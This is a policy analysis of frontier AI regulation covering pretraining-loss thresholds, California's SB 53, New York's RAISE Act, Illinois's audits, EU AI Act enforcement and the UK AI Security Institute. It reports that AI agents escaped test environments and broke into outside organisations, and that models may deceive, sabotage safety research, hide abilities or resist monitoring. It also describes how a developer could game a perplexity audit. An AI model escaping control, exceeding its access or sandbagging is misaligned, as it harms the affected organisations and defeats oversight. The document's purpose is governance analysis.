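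OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. A rule restricting models whose perplexity fell below a limit just under GPT-4's could have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

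The proposal is only an outline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They write that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal names a measurable quantity, but it does set a trigger and a duty without a penalty for breaking the rules.

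### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days later by publishing his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic scored on its own version of the Capabilities Index:

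| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in their scores. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate its minimum capabilities, not its maximum.

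A limit could also change what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own control problems. They could also use the wait to invent better training methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that these unused methods could leak to other companies or produce a very fast jump once the limit ended.

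Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on normal text is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version. If a model with a perplexity of 2 were altered to assign a probability of one in a million to one word in every hundred, its perplexity would rise to about 2.28. On OpenAI's trend since early 2026, that increase could hide roughly a year of progress.

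Companies can also report incomparable numbers without cheating, because their models divide text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 4 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a perplexity of 5 and its tokens average five. The second model is the better predictor despite its higher perplexity per token, because its perplexity per character is 1.38 (the fifth root of 5), compared with 1.41 (the fourth root of 4) for the first. Pachocki acknowledges that comparing companies is difficult, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of texts.

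Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable outsider enforces it, because it would slow development somewhat and could be improved later. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results.

Kaplan is right that a score for the finished model is closer to what regulators care about, but such a score is less precise than it looks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were given different tests. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law had set the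 threshold at 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above it. A general score also can't show whether a model is especially strong in programming or in virology.

### What a legal threshold could rest on

Rules based on a score are the easiest to enforce, because a company and a court can both check whether a model exceeds the limit. But no available score directly measures the dangers in SB 53. Perplexity can be measured early but misses much of a model's ability, while a laboratory trial comes close to measuring the real danger but produces results too late. A score is a poor basis for banning a release, but it could reasonably trigger closer examination, where a mistake would waste some testers' time.

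Companies now rely on expert judgement, which can take account of tools, access and weak tests. But each company judges its own product, and a finding of danger may delay a launch worth billions of dollars. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must define measurable risk tiers, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, but in both cases the developer decides where to set them. Outside experts would be more credible if they had access to the model without its safeguards.

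A duty to test requires the least agreement about what the results mean. It applies before anyone knows what a model can do, so a company can't avoid it by not looking for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers would have to specify how much effort testers must make and let outsiders repeat the tests. Otherwise, a company could comply by running a test designed to find nothing. For now, this is the firmest of the three options. Compute or spending would determine who must test, and outside experts would decide what the results require. Such a law would consist mostly of process-based duties, even if its purpose was to control capabilities.

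## The record of process rules in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws that consist mostly of process-based duties. Only California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a record, because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require less of developers than SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

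### What Newsom vetoed and what he signed

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, wanted SB 1047 to make developers write a safety plan before training a model, assess its risks before release and be able to shut it down. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would also have created a state board to oversee developers and banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the attorney general the auditor's unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest.

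SB 1047 also required reasonable care, so a company that wrote a poor plan and followed it perfectly could still have lost in court. The attorney general could have argued that a careful developer would have done more.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for whether it was being used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In his veto message, he also warned that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed, however, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before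 acting.

Both objections concern the trigger, yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has a compute threshold of the same size and also ignores where a model is used. The duties changed much more. SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists other omissions, including safety procedures before training, annual audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Penalties shrank too. SB 1047 allowed up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation, so the maximum was at least $10 million, given the bill's $100 million cost threshold. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

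Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI. It also noted that the new bill improved on the EU's law by making developers publish their safety plans, with redactions for trade secrets and security. In the EU, developers show these plans to regulators privately. The weaker bill met much less resistance, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records a state senate vote of 37 to 0.

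### What the three laws require

Under SB 53, a large developer's published safety framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, judges whether its safeguards are adequate, protects unreleased model weights from theft and uses outside assessors. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside assessors took part.

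The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Acme, the imaginary company whose engineers began using a dangerous model in August, would therefore have had to tell the state something about the model before the December blackout. But it might not have done so until November, and this duty would not have required it to stop using the model.

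New York's law largely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The legislature's version would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators in both states had voted for a rule about whether a model was safe enough to release, but neither governor accepted it.

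The start dates and deadlines below come from *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026), and the details of Illinois's audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |
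| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Must report |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects some whistleblowers, while New York's law has no whistleblower section of its own.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed New York's decision to match California, because companies would otherwise face a patchwork of state rules. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a wider consensus. But this agreement is weak evidence that the approach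 works, because Governor Hochul matched New York's law to California's before the California law, SB 53, had taken effect.

### The frameworks that developers brought to the law

Most leading developers already had safety policies, so SB 53 began by turning existing promises into legal obligations. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, a month before the law took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few companies quantified how much risk they would accept or searched systematically for dangers not yet identified.

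A company with a low grade isn't necessarily careless. The grades are based on written policies, and staff may do more than a policy requires. Some of the criteria may also be hard for any company to meet, because the field has so little accident data. But only written commitments are enforceable under SB 53, so the law doesn't stop a company from dropping its other precautions. The grades cover policies from before SB 53 applied, so they can't show whether the law has improved them.

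### Incidents that nobody had to report

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

California's SB 53 did not require a report of the best-known incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Under SB 53, companies must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must report deception by a model only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke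 it. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that legislators had weakened the bill so that companies would have to report hacking only when it caused physical harm.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have solved this problem, because it applies only to incidents that qualify. SB 1047 might have, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the break-in. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the wording gives him a reasonable case if the models involved were large enough for the bill to apply.

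OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and then asked California for a stricter law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would close the gap that the July incident revealed, but it might not cover other kinds of incident, such as a model sabotaging its own developer's safety research without touching anyone else's computers.

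### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53's first public test was over whether OpenAI had kept a promise in its own policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

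OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded to Fortune that the policy's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

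The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, and there is no public sign that the complaint led to a penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since investigated the July break-in, and the state sued OpenAI over it in November. As late as August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

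The dispute is some evidence in the law's favour. Outsiders could compare a company's conduct with its published promises, and the company had to answer them. Before 2026, breaking such a promise would have been embarrassing but probably lawful. The dispute also illustrates how developers benefit from vague wording. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards can defend almost anything it does, whereas anyone could tell whether it kept a promise not to release a model until outside hackers had failed for 30 days to bypass its safeguards.

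### Can a company promise little and keep it?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained to Fortune about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company could choose its own safety plan and change it when it liked, as long as it did not break the plan or lie about it. A legal duty to follow their plans may even encourage companies to promise less in them.

Companies have loosened their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals continued. OpenAI made its change five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so fear of the law is unlikely to explain it. Competition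 is the more likely cause in both cases, and SB 53 does little to counter it because the law lets a company weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A long series of violations could cost several million dollars, but any developer with more than $500 million in revenue could treat that as a business expense, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

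Supporters of SB 53 reply that the law was never meant to settle what counts as safe. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described it as a way to generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting such laws into practice, argues that lawmakers face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, while companies hold most of the expertise. It concludes that the state should let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the results, and use what it learns to write better rules. The guide calls SB 53 a first step and says that California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, obtain enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

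The first year supports only part of this argument. Published frameworks gave the Midas Project something to check and graders something to compare. But California learned about the year's most informative incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The state may have learned more from the summaries about internal use, but outsiders can't judge that because the summaries are confidential. California is also slower to act on evidence than it would have been under an earlier draft of SB 53, which let the attorney general make rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

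Someone also has to check what developers disclose. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection. The final law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that their company had skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

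### What auditors can add

An auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, outsiders had only OpenAI's published documents. An auditor with access to the company's records could have asked what staff understood the rule to mean before the release, and whether they had tested the model's autonomy. OpenAI would also have had a reason to write a clearer rule if it had expected an auditor to ask what the rule meant.

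But an audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. Suppose Acme's framework promises to test each model for cyberattack ability, and its staff spend one afternoon testing a model on a single simulated power station. An auditor who checks only compliance has to pass Acme. An auditor who also judges whether the tests were adequate could fail it, but would need a standard for how much testing is enough. Illinois's annual audits will therefore do more to make companies keep their promises than to prevent weak promises, unless auditors can also judge the frameworks themselves.

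If an auditor visits Acme every January and Acme releases a model in February, it might be eleven months before anyone outside the company examines its preparations for the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditors.

Auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill may have to accept restrictive terms. After the July break-in, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and that the groups agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it responded. A legal right of access would have let them choose their own questions.

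Who hires the auditor can matter as much as what the auditor may see. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. A state could similarly assign auditors to frontier AI developers and have a second team repeat some of their tests, although frontier AI has no instrument as simple as a pollution meter.

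Few people would be available to work as auditors. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would protect auditors' independence but leave even fewer candidates.

California began to organise the AI auditing profession in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for recognising independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors by 2029, after which only registered people may carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first such law in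 the country, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to pass one, after Connecticut and Virginia.

SB 813's framework is voluntary, and neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. California is creating a supply of auditors before it has created much demand for them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told legislators that separate Californian standards would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still being developed. This concern is fair because an auditor might soon have to apply different tests in California and Illinois. But Illinois needs competent auditors by 2028, and waiting for an international standard could leave it without any. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, found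 that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

### The Assure Act

After the summer's incidents, Newsom moved back towards the bill he had vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including one for a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 7 December, legislators introduced the Assure Act, which goes further than SB 1047 in some respects. It would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major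 AI companies*).

State senators also presented a package of bills that day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists stronger human oversight, safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have proposed what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits" on AI development.

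Resident auditors would avoid the delay that weakens an annual audit. At Acme, they could have seen the July test results within days. But Acme finished training in June, so an order to stop training would have come too late, and its engineers could still have begun using the model in August. To prevent that, the state would need authority over internal deployment as well as training.

The Assure Act would also need a workable definition of an emergency. If officials had to wait for an actual attack, they would act almost as late as a court hearing a lawsuit. Letting them act on a worrying test result would make the process-based law depend on a capability-based trigger, and it is difficult to measure what a model can do. Officials would have to decide quickly on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken order could cost a developer millions of dollars a day. Auditors who already knew the company's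 systems could help them decide, which may be the best reason to have auditors in place before anything goes wrong.

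## Government testing and enforcement in the EU and the UK

The European Commission already has some of the powers that California's Assure Act would create. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from frontier developers, test their models, order changes and impose large fines. The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models but has no legal power over the companies that make them.

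### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts four extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale threats to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and secure the models and the computers that hold them.

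These duties are process-based, but unlike most of SB 53's, they don't depend on what a company has promised. A developer's evaluations must reflect the state of the art and its cybersecurity must be "adequate", so a company can follow its own policy and still break the law. This is at least a partial exception to ARI's complaint that no law requires safety practices to be adequate to the risk, depending on how strictly the Commission interprets these terms.

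### From duties to steps

The Act states duties in terms such as "adequate", which are too vague for a developer to plan around. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns those duties into concrete steps. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission and finished in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, the longest of three, applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and shows it to the AI Office. For every model, the company must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation of people. It defines tiers of risk, tests the model against them and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also let qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company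 has searched for evaluators and found none.

The Code's signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. California and New York both dropped a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which their governors would not sign, before their laws were final. The Code keeps a weaker version, in which each company defines "acceptable" for itself. But the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can argue that a company with very lenient risk tiers has failed in its duty under the Act.

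The Code also gives signatories firm deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt, a case California's reporting rule didn't cover in July.

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to meet the substance of the Code's chapters in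 some other way.

Here is how the two systems would treat Acme, the imaginary developer, if it had signed the Code:

| Month | At Acme | Under EU rules | In the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP | Notifies the Commission within two weeks, then has four weeks to finish its framework | No duty |
| March to June | Trains the model | Runs lighter tests at points set in its framework and protects the weights | No duty |
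| July | Finds that the model can attack power stations | Decides whether the risk is acceptable before continuing | May tell the AI Security Institute |
| August | Staff start using the model | Disputed | No duty |
| October | Releases the model | Must have finished a full assessment and normally sent the AI Office a report | May have invited the institute to test it |
| December | Criminals cause a blackout and patients die | Reports within ten days of learning of the model's role, or two if the damage to the grid counts as irreversible | No AI-specific duty to report |

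Under the rules in the EU column, Acme sends its report and releases the model without waiting for permission. The AI Office reads the report afterwards. Drug companies, by contrast, can't sell a new medicine in Europe until regulators have approved it.

### Does the Act cover a model before release?

The Act's biggest legal problem is marked only as "disputed" in the table. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but its duty to reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development.

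One way to reconcile the two is to consider the developer's intent. Acme would have the duties from the start of training if it plans to sell the model, but not if it is only running an experiment. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading, because they treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. Acme would then be covered in August, since it meant to release the model in October. A rival that built the same model only for its own engineers might not be covered, although they could do just as much damage with it.

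A company could avoid the duties for its most capable model by keeping it in-house and selling a weaker one, though a cautious company might do the same for good reasons. A recital to the Act narrows this gap a little by treating purely internal use as outside the rules only if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

The question became a practical one in the summer of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model under test gained access to three other organisations. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the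 incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's argument is reasonable, because if the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would add almost nothing to the duty to reduce risk. But exemptions are usually meant to have some effect too, and this one explicitly mentions testing. If the Commission fines a company on this basis, the company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may take years to decide whether the Commission is right.

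### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act gives the Commission escalating powers, starting with requests to a developer for documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can require access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through appointed experts. It can then order the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) includes evaluation before release among these powers, though the research exemption makes that the least certain of them.

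Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The Commission started with its mildest enforcement step, formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their four additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. More than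 30 companies got separate questions about copyright.

A company that ignores such a request gets a second one and can be fined if it ignores that too, so the first round was lenient. Virkkunen said some developers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office followed up in November by asking how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that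 new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December, Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. Nobody had been fined, and the Commission had not publicly ordered a developer to restrict or recall a model.

This response to the summer's incidents is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months, but it is quicker than most lawsuits. The regulator has got answers that a British or Californian official could not have compelled at the time, though the public can't yet see whether those answers made anyone safer.

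The Commission's knowledge still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese business newspaper article, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk describes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

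The AI Office has opened a complaint form, a whistleblower channel and a route for companies that build on other firms' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had already counted above the EU's threshold by mid-2025. The unit can do serious work on a few models a year, but it can't repeat every developer's tests, and its staff will spend much of their time reading reports.

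### Testing by agreement in the UK

The British government founded the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of its international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, tries to break their safeguards, and studies how well people can control them. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit has now. Unlike the EU's unit, it has no powers.

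The institute's work helps developers as well as governments. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the second. These results show developers how well their safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker, and the public that the safeguards had improved but could still be beaten.

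The institute has access to models because companies grant it voluntarily. They agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, and several later signed memoranda with the UK that are not legally binding. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was worried by Politico's reports that the institute had been unable to get some models before their release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No official could settle the dispute, because nobody enforces commitments of this kind.

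Access has improved since then. For example, the institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. But outside evaluators need more than permission to run tests. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for AI, told the Prime Minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

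Suppose Acme invites the institute to test its model in September, and the testers get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon. They can tell Acme and ministers, but Acme can still release the model in October.

One argument for keeping this arrangement is that companies may show more to a body that can't punish them, including versions of a model without safeguards and details of their security. If the institute became a regulator, companies might start bringing lawyers to its meetings. British aviation partly solves this problem by separating investigation from regulation. Accident investigators have a legal right to examine wreckage and question witnesses, but they don't assign blame, and a separate authority regulates the airlines. Parliament could give the institute a legal right of access and leave fines to a separate regulator. Companies would still worry that the institute might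 pass information to the regulator, so they would have to trust that the two were separate.

### The British bill that never arrived

Labour, then in opposition, promised early in 2024 to replace voluntary testing with a legal requirement to share test results. It won the election that July and said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, that it would seek suitable legislation on the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was still planning to make the companies' testing agreements binding. Ministers then delayed the bill several times and have never introduced it.

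After the summer's incidents, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September 2026. She asked what companies must report after such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A month later, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

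An October 2026 clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offers a narrower route. The bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, mainly updates security duties for organisations that run essential services such as electricity and healthcare, and extends them to data centres and firms that manage other companies' computers. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety in October 2026 and promised to judge the bill's proposed protections against evidence about how companies test for safety and report incidents (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

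A cybersecurity bill has the advantage of already being before Parliament. It is a sensible place for rules about AI agents that break into other people's systems, but rules about a model that helps someone grow a virus would fit poorly there, so a government that relied on this bill alone would probably need another one later.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles on AI to come before a dedicated British bill. Britain will pursue an international agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI, and offered four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts,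 possibly based inside the companies, should check how developers manage risk. AI should do good, which for Burnham includes keeping powerful models away from bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the same position.

Burnham told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and the AI Security Institute had just warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Yet the government has no frontier AI law. The principles describe duties but don't specify what triggers them or any penalty for breaching them. In that respect they resemble what companies agreed to at Bletchley in 2023.

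### The ten gaps

Twelve days before Burnham spoke, Byrne's committee had published a much more detailed programme. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute but observes that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, in the committee's view, can't guarantee that the institute sees models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when official and company assessments differ. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. Most of them have some counterpart in EU law:

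| Gap in the UK | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | Companies that sign the Code set their own risk tiers |
| Legal powers to get access to models | The Commission can require access |
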